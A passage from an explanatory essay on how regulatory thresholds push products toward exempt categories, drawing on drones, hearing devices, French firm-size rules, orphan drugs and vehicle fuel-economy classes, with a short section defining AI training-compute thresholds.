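# How regulatory thresholds redirect innovation toward unregulated categories

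## What a regulatory threshold is and how it can redirect innovation

A regulatory threshold is a numerical limit or category boundary at which legal duties begin or become heavier. Such thresholds determine whether a drone's owner must register it, or whether a medical device's maker must test it on patients before selling it. Developers can reduce their legal duties by changing the product, its description or where they sell it so that lighter rules apply.

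Hearing aids and personal sound amplification products illustrate the point. Both are small devices that make sound louder for the wearer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts that their technology may be similar and distinguishes them by intended use. Manufacturers offer hearing aids to people with impaired hearing, and amplifiers to people with normal hearing who want to listen for birds, prey or a distant lecturer.

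The FDA's *Regulatory Requirements for Hearing Aid Devices and Personal Sound Amplification Products* (2022) sets out different duties for makers of hearing aids and makers of amplifiers. Hearing aid makers must report adverse events, follow specific labelling rules and, for models sold over the counter, meet design and performance requirements. Amplifier makers do not have to register with the agency or list their products. They have only the duties that apply to any electronic product that emits sound, such as reporting defects and repairing, replacing or buying back units where the rules require it. Advertising can be enough to change how an amplifier is regulated. If the maker promotes it as a less expensive alternative to a hearing aid, the FDA will generally treat it as a medical device. The agency will generally do the same with software that fits the sound to a user's hearing loss.

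Under device law, amplifiers are an exempt category, meaning a class of products that a rule leaves out or treats more lightly. Premarket approval is the permission a regulator must give before a product may be sold, and in US device law the term also names the strictest route to market. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, an applicant on this route must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and may not market it until the agency agrees. Cochlear implants, which surgeons place inside the ear, need premarket approval, but ordinary hearing aids do not.

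Other thresholds are plain numbers. The FAA's *How to Register Your Drone*, from the US aviation regulator, exempts recreational drones under 250 grams from registration. From 250 grams upward, the owner pays $5 for three years, marks the aircraft with a registration number and must comply with Remote ID, a system by which a drone broadcasts its identity and position. The Chinese manufacturer DJI built its Mavic Mini to weigh 249 grams. In Japan, where the limit at the time was 200 grams, it sold a version of the same size that weighed 199. A DJI representative confirmed that the company had created the Japanese model to fit the rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*

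Many thresholds are also notches, points at which going slightly over causes a jump in the total tax or regulatory burden. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives an example from property tax. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for apartments of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so passing 120 square metres added about 1,682 shekels to the bill. Slemrod reports hearing that some buyers responded by buying two adjacent apartments below the limit and knocking down the wall between them. Drone owners also face a jump, though mostly in paperwork. When DJI gave a later Mini a weight tolerance of plus or minus 4 grams, the trade publication DroneDJ (2025) pointed out that pilots could no longer assume their drones weighed less than 250 grams, and that in many countries exceeding that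 weight brings registration, licensing or tighter limits on where they may fly.

A notch matters most for products whose best design lies a little beyond it. Suppose that crossing a weight limit costs a manufacturer $2 million in tests. The manufacturer will keep a small battery if a bigger one would add $1 million to profits, but will pay for the tests if it would add $10 million. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, apply the same logic to a tax on goods with two characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and style, where the rate rises when one of them exceeds a threshold. Buyers who already wanted a product below the threshold change nothing, and buyers with a strong taste for the heavily taxed characteristic pay the higher rate. The buyers in between switch to a product exactly at the threshold, and firms supply it.

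Gillitzer and colleagues call this tax-driven product innovation, and they expect it under many regulatory provisions as well as taxes. One of their examples is an American excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, which manufacturers avoided by making arrows 17.9 inches long. In the model, firms only repackage characteristics they already know how to combine, so it describes design choices better than it describes research into things nobody can yet make.

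### Four responses to a threshold

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (Stewart, 2010) distinguishes compliance innovation from circumventive innovation. In compliance innovation, firms develop something new that satisfies the rule, as when vehicle makers meet an emissions limit with a cleaner engine. In circumventive innovation, the new product falls outside the rule, as when a bank responds to a regulation on cheques by developing electronic transfers. Stewart expects circumvention where a rule is narrow in scope and compliance where it is broad. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review for the UK's innovation agency, repeats the distinction. However, "circumventive innovation" doesn't specify how much the product has changed, and it doesn't cover firms that give up or sell abroad, so four narrower terms are more useful.

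Redirection is a move of research or design effort from one kind of product to another because their regulatory burdens differ. Suppose a country requires premarket approval for every device that diagnoses disease, and a company there has designed a wristband to detect irregular heartbeats. The company might redirect its engineers to a band that records hours of sleep, because that band needs no approval. If it instead cancelled the wristband, dismissed the engineers and built nothing else, that would be abandonment.

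The company could also leave the sensor and software unchanged, remove every mention of heart disease from the packaging and sell the band as a fitness accessory. This is relabelling, a change in a product's legal category with little or no change in the product. The regulator may not accept the new label, because agencies such as the FDA also look at advertising claims. Finally, the company could choose relocation, launching the same product with its original description in a neighbouring country that has no such rule.

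Firms may combine these, and the difference between redirection and relabelling is one of degree. An arrow a tenth of an inch shorter is much the same to an archer, so that case is close to relabelling. Slemrod describes a more substantial change in Indonesia, where lower taxes on motorcycles than on cars led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers. Somebody had to design that vehicle, and it would probably have had few buyers if cars and motorcycles had been taxed equally.

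### Who gains and who loses

Keeping the four apart matters because they affect the public differently. After abandonment, nobody gets the product's benefits or suffers its harms. After relabelling, people use the same product with fewer checks on it. They lose protection, perhaps without knowing it, unless the checks were pointless, in which case they lose little and may pay less. The FDA's *Hearing Aids and Personal Sound Amplification Products* warns consumers that amplifiers may be more variable than hearing aids because they fall under the rules for consumer electronics. Relocation passes the benefits and risks of an early launch to people in another country.

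Redirection is harder to judge, since it can lose a valuable product, gain a safer one or just move the risk. Small drones offer some support for each reading. The 199-gram Mavic Mini sold in Japan was less useful than the heavier model because its smaller battery allowed only 18 minutes of flight instead of 30. But DJI argues in *Why Did DJI Create a 249-Gram Drone?* that a customer who picks a Mini over a heavier drone is flying more safely. The company has an interest in this claim, but its reasoning resembles that of the expert committee that proposed the 250-gram figure in 2015, which calculated how fast a drone would fall and with how much energy it would hit someone.

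Japan's next change shows how risk might move below a regulatory threshold. From June 20, 2022, the transport ministry lowered its limit from 200 grams to 100. The MLIT's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (2022), the ministry's guide for owners, explains that drones under 200 grams had improved, that some could now fly stably outdoors and that the ministry expected more of them. Weight had therefore become a poorer guide to what an exempt drone could do. The ministry does not attribute the improvement to the old limit, however, and better motors and batteries might have produced it anyway.

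A threshold can be well designed even if developers respond to it. Slemrod points out that a new good placed just past a line can be the best choice for its maker and buyer without being the best for society. But regulators cannot write a separate rule for every product, and Gillitzer and colleagues show that when tax instruments are limited in this way, the best available system generally includes some notches. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar position on practical grounds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and saying that policymakers should be ready to replace the quantity a threshold measures as well as the number at which it is set. Judging a threshold requires knowing how large the response is and weighing the losses it causes against the protection the rule provides.

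### Why redirection is hard to observe

A product that nobody develops leaves no sales figures, no accident reports and usually no public document. A researcher can count the sleep-tracking wristbands on the market, but not the heart monitors that the same engineers would otherwise have built. A large and growing exempt category is little proof by itself that a threshold redirected innovation, because demand, science and prices also affect research. People may buy light drones because they fit in a coat pocket. A discovery can make one disease easier to treat than another, and a cheaper component can make a whole class of products profitable in the same year that the law changes.

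The usual measures of innovation do not solve the problem. According to Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, research and development spending may reflect the cost of compliance more than creativity, patent counts vary by industry, and studies of start-ups tend to observe only the firms that survived. Stewart adds that firms that expect a rule may start adapting before it exists, or suspend investment until they know what it will require. A study that compares the years before and after the rule took effect will then count part of the response as if it came before the rule.

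The research is also uneven. Stewart found that the literature dealt almost exclusively with broad rules, and therefore with compliance innovation. Fifteen years later, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah found that most studies still covered well-established sectors and tended to examine one type of regulation in isolation. A study limited to the regulated product may record a decline without tracking where the engineers or money went.

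Given these difficulties, three questions are useful for judging any study of a threshold: what is being compared, whether the product itself changed, and where the effort came from. The evidence on the Mavic Mini is unusually good on the first two. The comparison is between two versions of one drone from one maker, sold under different weight limits, so differences in science or in the firm's skill can hardly explain why one is 50 grams lighter. The product itself changed, because the lighter version has a smaller battery and a shorter flight time. There is almost no evidence on the third question. The manufacturer's statement shows why the lighter version exists, but not whether its engineers would otherwise have worked on a larger drone, a better camera or nothing at all.

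Most evidence on the first question is weaker than this. Researchers rarely have a manufacturer's admission, so they must infer the motive from a pattern, such as an unusual concentration of products just on the favourable side of a limit (known as bunching). Each kind of comparison has its own rival explanations, because countries differ in wealth as well as in law, and diseases differ in biology as well as in the length of the trials that regulators expect.

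### Terms for AI models

The same questions apply to AI thresholds, though the units are less familiar. Bommasani and colleagues mention two possible measures, the number of users and the amount of computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. A compute threshold is a legal limit stated in training compute.

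The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review.

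Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula, which *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) applies to small language models. If a model has N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and processes D tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), training takes about 6ND FLOP. Of this, 2ND runs the text through the model and 4ND calculates how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling the text alone would bring it to 1.2 × 10^25, past the 10^25 threshold in one existing AI law.

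Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the two "student" and "teacher", and describes the method as a cheap way for a model to gain more powerful capabilities. How much compute it takes depends on what one counts. If the teacher scores every training text, the formula gains a term of 2ND, where N is the teacher's parameter count. A teacher ten times the student's size therefore adds over three times the compute used to train the student, not counting the compute that trained the teacher.

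Post-training is training after the first large run on general data. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and refining a model for particular tasks. According to the same international report, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training, so two models with nearly equal first runs can differ considerably in what they can do.

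## Bunching below a size limit: the basic model and evidence from French firms

The drone maker that keeps a small battery to avoid $2 million in tests is comparing its profit with that battery to its profit with a larger one. A short model of this comparison can be used to predict which products will stop at a limit and which will cross it. Economists have looked for the same pattern among French firms, whose legal duties increase sharply at 50 employees.

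### A model of stopping at the limit

Suppose a project of type a earns aq − q²/2 when its developer builds it at size q. The first term is the value of the project's size, which is greater for projects with a higher a. The second is the cost, which rises faster as the project gets bigger. Without regulation, the developer chooses q = a and earns a²/2, so a project of type 11 earns the most at size 11, which is 60.5.

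Now a law imposes a one-off cost F on every project larger than T. A developer whose best size is above T can build at that size and earn a²/2 − F, or stop at exactly T and earn aT − T²/2. Leaving F aside, the larger size is worth more by

a²/2 − (aT − T²/2) = (a − T)²/2

and the developer stops at T if this amount is less than F.

Suppose the size limit T is 10 and the cost F of crossing it is 2. A developer with a project of type 11 stops at 10 because doing so loses only 0.5. With type 13 the loss would be 4.5, so the developer pays F and crosses. At type 12 the loss equals F, so types 10 to 12 all bunch at size 10 and no project has a size between 10 and 12. If F rises to 8, types 10 to 14 bunch. Quadrupling the cost only doubles the range because the loss from stopping grows with the square of the distance between the project's type and the limit.

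A project of type 20 would lose 50 by stopping at 10, so its developer exceeds the limit. The developer still builds at size 20, because the fixed cost F is the same at 20 as at 15. A fixed cost takes money from large projects without changing their size, whereas a duty that grows with size would make them smaller. If every unit of size above the limit also cost an extra 1, the same developer would build at 19.

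In the model, developers can respond only by making the same project smaller. They never abandon a project, because stopping at T always earns something, and they cannot relabel it or launch it abroad.

### How researchers estimate bunching

Researchers observe only the sizes that developers chose, not the sizes they would have chosen without the limit. Suppose that without the limit there would be 100 projects for each unit of size. If the regulatory cost F is 2, the 200 projects that would have been between 10 and 12 pile up at 10. A researcher who knew there would be 100 projects per unit could divide the 200 extra projects by 100 to get a range of 2, then calculate a cost of 2²/2, or 2. Calculating the cost also relies on the profit formula. If deviating from the best size reduced profit by twice as much, the same pile-up would imply twice the regulatory cost.

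The figure of 100 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the world without the limit. Researchers usually fit a curve to sizes well away from the limit and extend it across the sizes near it. The excess below the limit should then roughly match the number missing above it.

Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) used this method on payroll data in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, a note for the French government's strategy agency. They plotted the number of firms against firm size, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line to firms with 12 to 150 full-time-equivalent employees. They left firms with 30 to 70 employees out of the fit because they thought the limit might have affected how many firms there were at those sizes. From 2015 to 2022, there were on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicted.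 If all the excess firms had crossed the limit, France would have had about 15% more firms with 50 or more employees in 2018.

These results depend on the assumption that the line would be straight without the limit. Studies of American and Japanese firms have found a similar regularity, but Mikayelyan and colleagues warn that other economic, social or institutional causes could also bend the line. Their doubt is reasonable because the bulge begins 20 employees below the limit that is supposed to cause it. The method also needs many observations on both sides of a limit, so it suits Japanese cars, which fuel-economy rules sort by weight, better than the largest AI models.

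### Declared size and actual size

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (a committee of elected staff representatives), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, according to *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023). If it dismissed nine or more people together, it also had to follow a redundancy plan supervised by the labour ministry. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) puts the direct cost for a typical firm at tens of thousands of euros.

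Firms could also lose benefits at the same size. For example, holiday vouchers were exempt from social security contributions only in firms with fewer than 50 employees. A bunching estimate measures the response to all these changes together, so it cannot show how much of the response comes from works councils or from lost exemptions.

The pattern in French tax filings looks like the standard response to a notch at 50 employees. In 2018, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and only 537 declared 50, according to Mikayelyan and colleagues. But there is no visible bunching just below 50 in payroll data for the same year.

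*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022) explains most of the difference. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues used payroll records from 2002 to 2015 to recalculate each firm's headcount under the definition on the tax form. At every size, many firms got the number wrong, but the share declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the limit. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 exactly two, a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

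Misreported headcounts affected whether firms had works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from around 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size did, even though the law referred to actual full-time-equivalent employment. Askenazy and colleagues point out that the headcount on the tax form did not affect a firm's taxes, so an error carried little risk. That headcount was also often the only figure a union could look up.

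Much of the spike at 49 therefore comes from firms underreporting their size, which is the counterpart of relabelling. A firm with 52 workers, for example, keeps all of them but reports 49. Anyone who applied the model above to the tax data would conclude that the limit had stopped thousands of firms from growing, when many had already grown past it.

Some firms may still actually limit their growth to stay below 50 employees. The share of firms that reach the next multiple of ten within three years generally increases with size, but in the payroll data it stalls before 50. Of firms with 36 to 39 employees in 2015, 40% had reached 40 by 2018. For firms with 46 to 49 employees, 39% had reached 50, and for those with 56 to 59, 48% had reached 60. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest. They found no sign that firms near the limit created subsidiaries, replaced workers with machines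 or took on more apprentices to avoid it, though they had no suitable data on subcontracting. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported their size later grew about as much as similar firms that did not.

Under a reform that took effect in 2020, many of the duties apply only after a firm has exceeded the limit for five consecutive years, which should give firms less reason to stay small. The estimated excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees did not shrink (it was 4,552 in 2019 and 4,792 in 2022). But in the tax filings, the ratio of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees to firms declaring 48 or 49 rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.52 in 2022. Firms seem to have changed what they declared more than how many people they employed. The reform may not be the only reason, since the ratio began to rise before 2020 and employers have received an official headcount each year since 2018.

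### Fewer patents just below 50

Aghion and colleagues asked whether the limit also affects invention. They matched patent filings to the tax records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007, each with between 10 and 100 employees when it entered the data. Only 4,084 filed any patent. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with employment, falls suddenly just below 50 employees, and then rises again, but less steeply. The researchers call the dip an "innovation valley".

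Firms near 50 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so the researchers also tested how firms responded to changes in export demand that they had not caused. A firm that already sold cars to China, for example, would benefit from a boom in Chinese car imports. For each of 20,640 exporting manufacturers, the researchers measured the growth of foreign demand for the products it had sold in its first recorded year, excluding imports from France. A 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. The response was significantly weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees, even after the researchers allowed each firm its own trend.

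Their explanation is a notch in the reward for innovation. In their model a firm is a collection of product lines, each successful innovation adds one line, and employment grows in proportion. The regulation acts as a tax at rate τ on all the profits of a firm at or above the limit. If a line earns 1, then:

- a firm far below the limit gains 1 from an innovation;
- a firm already above it gains 1 − τ;
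- a firm one line short gains only 1 − nτ, where n is the number of lines at the limit, because the tax now falls on its existing lines too.

Jerusalem's property tax had the same feature. With the researchers' values, τ is about 2.6% and n is about 14, so the reward just below the limit falls by about 37%. They also assume research costs that make innovation vary with the square of the reward, so innovation is about 60% lower just below the limit and 5% lower above it.

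The recurring tax therefore changes the behavior of large firms that cross the threshold, whereas a fixed cost would not. Aghion and colleagues chose a recurring tax because a fixed cost would matter little to a firm with thousands of workers, so it would barely change the number of very large firms. In the French tax data, however, there are fewer firms than expected at every size above 50 workers.

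To estimate τ, they compare how steeply patenting rises with employment on each side of the limit. The slope is 1.801 for firms with fewer than 45 employees and 1.709 for those with 50 or more. The ratio of the second slope to the first, 0.949, corresponds to a 2.6% tax on profit. Extending the model to the whole economy, they calculate that the regulation reduces innovation by 5.7% and lowers annual growth from 1.72% to 1.62%. The welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption. About 80% of the lost innovation comes from existing firms doing less research at a given size, and hardly any comes from the shift towards smaller firms.

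These figures are very uncertain. The two slopes differ by 0.092, while the standard error of the first alone is 0.105. When the researchers drew slopes at random to reflect this uncertainty, the middle half of the results ran from a 1% loss of innovation to a 10.5% loss. Varying the assumed research costs within the range of earlier studies gave losses between 2.9% and 9.2%. The estimate differed much less between versions of the paper; it was 5.4% in the 2021 working paper and 5.8% in a March 2023 draft. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the welfare figure also leaves out whatever workers gain from the duties.

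Misreporting is also a problem, because the study takes employment from tax filings. Aghion and colleagues reply that payroll data have errors too, with up to 18% of the values for hours estimated, and that their estimate of the tax, τ, compares firms well away from 49 employees. This reply is stronger for τ than for the dip or the export test, which both depend on firms that declared 45 to 49 employees. Some of those firms really had more than 50, and Askenazy and colleagues found that under-reporting firms performed worse economically than honest firms of similar size, often years beforehand. Part of the dip could therefore arise because weaker firms declare 49 employees, rather than because firms decide to stop inventing.

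### Minor and major inventions

The missing patents are mostly minor ones. Aghion and colleagues compared the 10% of patents most cited by later patents with the other 90%. Below the limit, the dip is clear for the less-cited patents and barely visible for the most-cited, and only the less-cited show a significantly weaker response to export demand. A second measure, based on how much a patent's text differs from earlier patents in its field, gives similar results. Major patents are rare, so a moderate fall in their number could go undetected.

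The basic model suggests why a size limit might affect small improvements and breakthroughs differently. A small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 resembles a project of type 11, whose modest gain is not worth the cost of crossing the limit. A breakthrough that takes the firm to 70 is more like a project of type 20. When Aghion and colleagues allow for both kinds of invention, their estimate of lost innovation falls only slightly, to 5.3%, because most inventions are minor.

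They cite a study by Griffith and Macartney that found the opposite. It compared patenting by subsidiaries of the same multinational companies in countries with stricter and looser employment protection. Subsidiaries under stricter protection produced fewer radical innovations but not fewer incremental ones. The two findings may be compatible, because the studies examine different rules. Laws that make dismissal expensive can apply to firms of any size, so a firm cannot outgrow them with a breakthrough. These laws may also hurt risky projects most, because they make it harder to reduce staff when a project fails. But countries differ in much besides employment law, a problem that the comparison within France avoids.

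The French data also contain some evidence of redirection. When export demand grew, firms just below the limit filed more patents for automation, which could let them produce more without hiring, and fewer other patents. For the rest of the missing patents, the study does not establish whether firms moved the money to other work or spent less on research.

### The orphan-drug limit

The French limit applies to firms whatever they make, but American law has a limit that applies more directly to the choice of product. A drug generally qualifies for orphan status if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The developer then receives a tax credit for clinical trials and, after approval, seven years in which the FDA will not normally approve a competitor's version of the same drug for that disease. In the model, F is the value of these benefits, which a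 company loses by choosing a disease above the limit.

A company developing a drug for a common disease can seek orphan status for a narrower group of patients. The FDA accepts such a subset only if some property of the drug, such as its toxicity or the way it works, makes the drug unsuitable for the other patients. Pfizer's crizotinib, for example, obtained orphan status for lung cancers with certain genetic changes, although lung cancer as a whole affects far more patients than the limit allows. The drug blocks proteins that those changes make overactive, so the division has a biological basis.

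Counting such cases can show how often companies use narrow definitions, but not how many would have tested the drug more widely without the benefits. Restricting the description of a drug that would also help other patients is close to relabelling, while dropping a treatment for a common cancer to develop one for a rare form is redirection. Bunching is a poor test for either. Companies could subdivide diseases frequently without producing a pile-up just below the limit, because a genetic subset may contain 10,000 patients rather than 199,000.

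## Vehicle data: Japanese weight classes and American light trucks

The orphan-drug law bases a company's benefits on how many people have a disease, although its purpose is to get more treatments developed. Economists call this attribute-based regulation. The regulator wants to change one characteristic of a product, but the strictness of the rule depends on another. Many countries' fuel-economy rules work this way, letting heavier or larger cars burn more fuel. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) examined whether manufacturers in Japan made their cars heavier in response.

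In their working paper of September 2014, Ito and Sallee write such a rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is fuel economy, a is the second characteristic, κ is a constant and σ(a) falls as a rises. Suppose that one more unit of fuel economy is worth λ to a manufacturer trying to comply. If a is weight, adding one unit of weight lowers the requirement by the slope of σ, so it is worth λ times that slope. The rule therefore subsidizes weight as well as fuel economy, and the steeper the slope, the larger the subsidy for weight.

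The United States bases a vehicle's fuel economy target on its footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four tires. The 2012 targets were 36.2 miles per gallon for the Honda Fit, which had a footprint of about 40 square feet, and 29.4 for the Chrysler 300, which had a footprint of 53. Over that range, each extra square foot lowered the target by about half a mile per gallon.

Regulators accept this side effect because a single target for all cars would be expensive to meet. A large Honda Accord would need a much bigger improvement than a small Volkswagen Jetta, and the last part of that improvement would cost far more than the same saving in the Jetta. Footprint targets require about the same improvement from both. But Ito and Sallee point out that letting manufacturers that beat the standard sell credits to those that miss it can even out costs without rewarding size. Kellogg (2019),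 in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, finds another reason for attribute-based targets in regulators' inability to predict demand for large cars. Even so, he concludes that the best fuel-economy targets would probably depend on attributes much less than current ones do.

### Japan's weight classes

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Ito and Sallee explain in an earlier draft, from February 2014, that the government divides cars into weight classes, finds the most fuel-efficient car in each, and multiplies its fuel economy by some factor to set a future target for the whole class.

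Suppose cars weighing 1,000 to 1,199 kilograms have a target of 18 kilometres per litre, and the next class has a target of 16. A car that weighs 1,150 kilograms and travels 17 kilometres per litre misses its target. If the manufacturer adds 50 kilograms, the car beats its new target even though the weight makes it slightly less efficient. The target is easier to meet just above each threshold, so bunching should appear at the bottom of each weight class.

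Ito and Sallee found such bunching, and in their 2018 article they conclude that weight increased in response to the regulation. In the September 2014 version, they estimate that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier by an average of 110 kilograms, which is about 11 kilograms per vehicle when spread over all vehicles. In the February draft, the share is the same and the average increase is about 100 kilograms.

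The added weight harms people who did not choose it, because a heavier car is more dangerous to anyone it hits. In February Ito and Sallee estimated this cost at $1,525 per affected car and $686 million a year, which implies about 450,000 affected cars. By September they had raised the annual figure to around $1 billion. Their estimate of the weight gain had risen by only about a tenth, so most of the increase probably comes from how they valued the danger. Neither annual figure includes the cost of extra fuel.

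The evidence that regulation caused the extra weight is strong. Richer buyers or a fashion for bigger cars would raise weights generally, but would not concentrate them at the exact points where the target drops. The cars also actually became heavier, whereas many of the French firms that declared 49 employees had not changed. But this is a mild form of redirection, because a family car with 110 kilograms added is still a family car. The bunching estimate also can't show whether the rule led manufacturers to develop different kinds of vehicle.

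### Redesigned cars, 2008 to 2012

In 2009, Japan introduced a subsidy that let Ito and Sallee study what manufacturers did with individual models. The main standard applied to a company's average, but the subsidy depended on each model's fuel economy and weight. To qualify, a model had to be above a stepped line on a graph of fuel economy against weight. Ito and Sallee call this a "double notch" because a manufacturer could cross the line by changing either one.

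The car in the example above could qualify under a line with the same steps if it gained one kilometre per litre or 50 kilograms. If its manufacturer adds the weight, that was presumably cheaper. For a model that starts 150 kilograms below the next class but only slightly short on fuel economy, a better engine is more attractive. The researchers compared models from 2008 with their 2012 versions to estimate what each kind of change cost. Unlike a single year's data, this comparison includes each model's starting point.

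They then used these costs to simulate three policies: weight-based targets, a flat target without trading, and a flat target with trading. Weight-based targets did better than a flat target without trading because they spread the costs more evenly, though the distortion of weight cancelled part of the gain. They did worse than a flat target with trading because weight is only a rough guide to how much it costs to improve a car.

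The slope also matters, and regulators often copy it from the relationship between size and fuel economy in existing or planned cars. According to Ito and Sallee, without trading, that slope is best only if manufacturers cannot change the attribute the standard is based on. If they can, the slope should be flatter, which leaves some differences in cost but gives manufacturers less reason to add weight. Ito and Sallee estimate that making Japan's standard 1% stricter raised vehicle weight by 0.16%.

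### The American light truck

American rules also distinguish passenger cars from light trucks. Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme in 1975, during the oil crisis, and the two classes have had separate standards for most of its history. From 1996 to 2004, each manufacturer's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. The 2024 rule would have widened the gap. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Rule for Fuel Economy Standards for Light- and Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, car standards were to rise by 2% a year from model year 2027, but light-truck standards only from 2029. By 2031, car standards would have been about 10% stricter and light-truck standards about 6% stricter.

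The law calls light trucks "non-passenger automobiles", but many of them mainly carry passengers. A pickup qualifies because of its open bed. S&P Global, a market analysis firm, described two other routes in December 2025. A vehicle with three rows of seats could qualify if the seats folded flat, stowed away or came out easily. A vehicle could also qualify as an off-roader by meeting the requirements for four of five measurements, such as its ground clearance and the steepness of the slope it can approach without scraping its front end. The off-road route also requires four-wheel drive or a loaded weight rating above 6,000 pounds.

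Two models show how manufacturers used the definition. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, launched in 2000, was a small five-seater with removable rear seats and a flat load floor. The rules did not then require a third row, so it counted as a light truck and raised the average fuel economy of a fleet full of pickups and large SUVs. For the 2005 model year, Subaru raised the Outback, a version of its Legacy car, enough to meet the off-road measurements. This was close to relabelling, because drivers got much the same car with more ground clearance. It is harder to say whether the PT Cruiser was relabelling, since its removable seats were also useful to owners.

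The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, thinks such cases became normal. Its *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to relax the standards and redraw the boundary, reports that 68% of new cars and light trucks met the light-truck definition. NHTSA argues that most of these were designed mainly to carry people and had extra features "solely to meet regulatory definitions". It also blames the separate standards for nearly eliminating the station wagon, which counted as a car, in favour of minivans and crossovers (SUVs built like cars), which usually counted as trucks. If NHTSA is right, this is a clear case of redirection, because manufacturers developed new kinds of family vehicle and stopped improving an old one.

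The footprint targets that have applied since model year 2011 still separate cars from light trucks. NHTSA adopted them partly because the earlier standards had encouraged small, light cars that protected their occupants less well in crashes. Because cars and light trucks have different footprint curves, a manufacturer can get an easier target by making a vehicle larger, qualifying it as a truck, or both. Ito and Sallee cite a simulation by Whitefoot and Skerlos, based on engineering costs and buyers' preferences, which predicted that larger footprints would be a major response to tighter standards.

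### How much of the SUV's rise is due to the rule?

Light trucks were about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975, and their share has since more than tripled. The comparison is approximate because the definition of a light truck has changed, but no plausible correction would eliminate the rise. The rise is far larger than the change in Japanese car weights, but it is also much harder to explain because several other things changed over the same fifty years.

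Fuel prices also affect light-truck sales. Americans bought fewer light trucks when fuel became expensive in 2008, and more when it became cheap again after 2014. But fuel prices explain these swings better than they explain the long rise in light trucks' share of sales. After inflation, fuel cost about as much in 2012 as in 1981, yet the light-truck share had roughly doubled.

Higher incomes and changing tastes probably matter more. Many drivers like sitting high up, and households with more money can afford a larger vehicle and its fuel. Europe's fuel rules count SUVs as cars, yet SUVs make up about half of new car sales there. This suggests that many Americans would have bought them without a favourable legal category. However, European targets depend on weight, which gives manufacturers some reason to build heavier vehicles.

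Manufacturers also had a profit motive to promote SUVs. In the 1990s an SUV could share its frame and engine with a pickup and sell for thousands of dollars more, as the Ford Explorer did. A weaker fuel standard would add to that profit by letting the manufacturer spend less on fuel economy. Part of the profit motive was therefore independent of the rule and part came from it, so a study that held profit margins constant would underestimate the rule's influence.

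In 1964 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on imported light trucks during a dispute over European duties on American chicken. The tariff protected domestic pickups from foreign competition and may have encouraged American companies to concentrate on them. But customs officials define trucks differently from NHTSA, and imported SUVs generally enter as cars. The tariff could have helped the early SUVs by making pickups more profitable, but it does little to explain the crossovers that replaced saloons and station wagons.

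It is therefore unclear how much of the increase the rule caused. NHTSA's account of the station wagon fits the timing and the incentives, but the agency was arguing for weaker standards, and minivans might have replaced wagons anyway because they hold more people. S&P Global expected that reclassifying crossovers as cars would probably not affect demand for them. If so, the classification now affects manufacturers' compliance calculations more than buyers' choices, though it could have mattered more in the 1980s, when companies were deciding which vehicles to develop.

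The Japanese method could answer part of the question. One of the off-road criteria is a ground clearance of at least 20 centimetres. Many crossovers with a clearance of exactly 20 centimetres would be good evidence that manufacturers designed them to qualify, but wouldn't show how many of their buyers would otherwise have bought a station wagon. To estimate that, a researcher would need to model what people would have chosen, and what companies would have offered, if cars and light trucks had faced the same standard since the 1970s. The model would require many assumptions about vehicles that nobody built.

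### Penalties and reclassification since 2025

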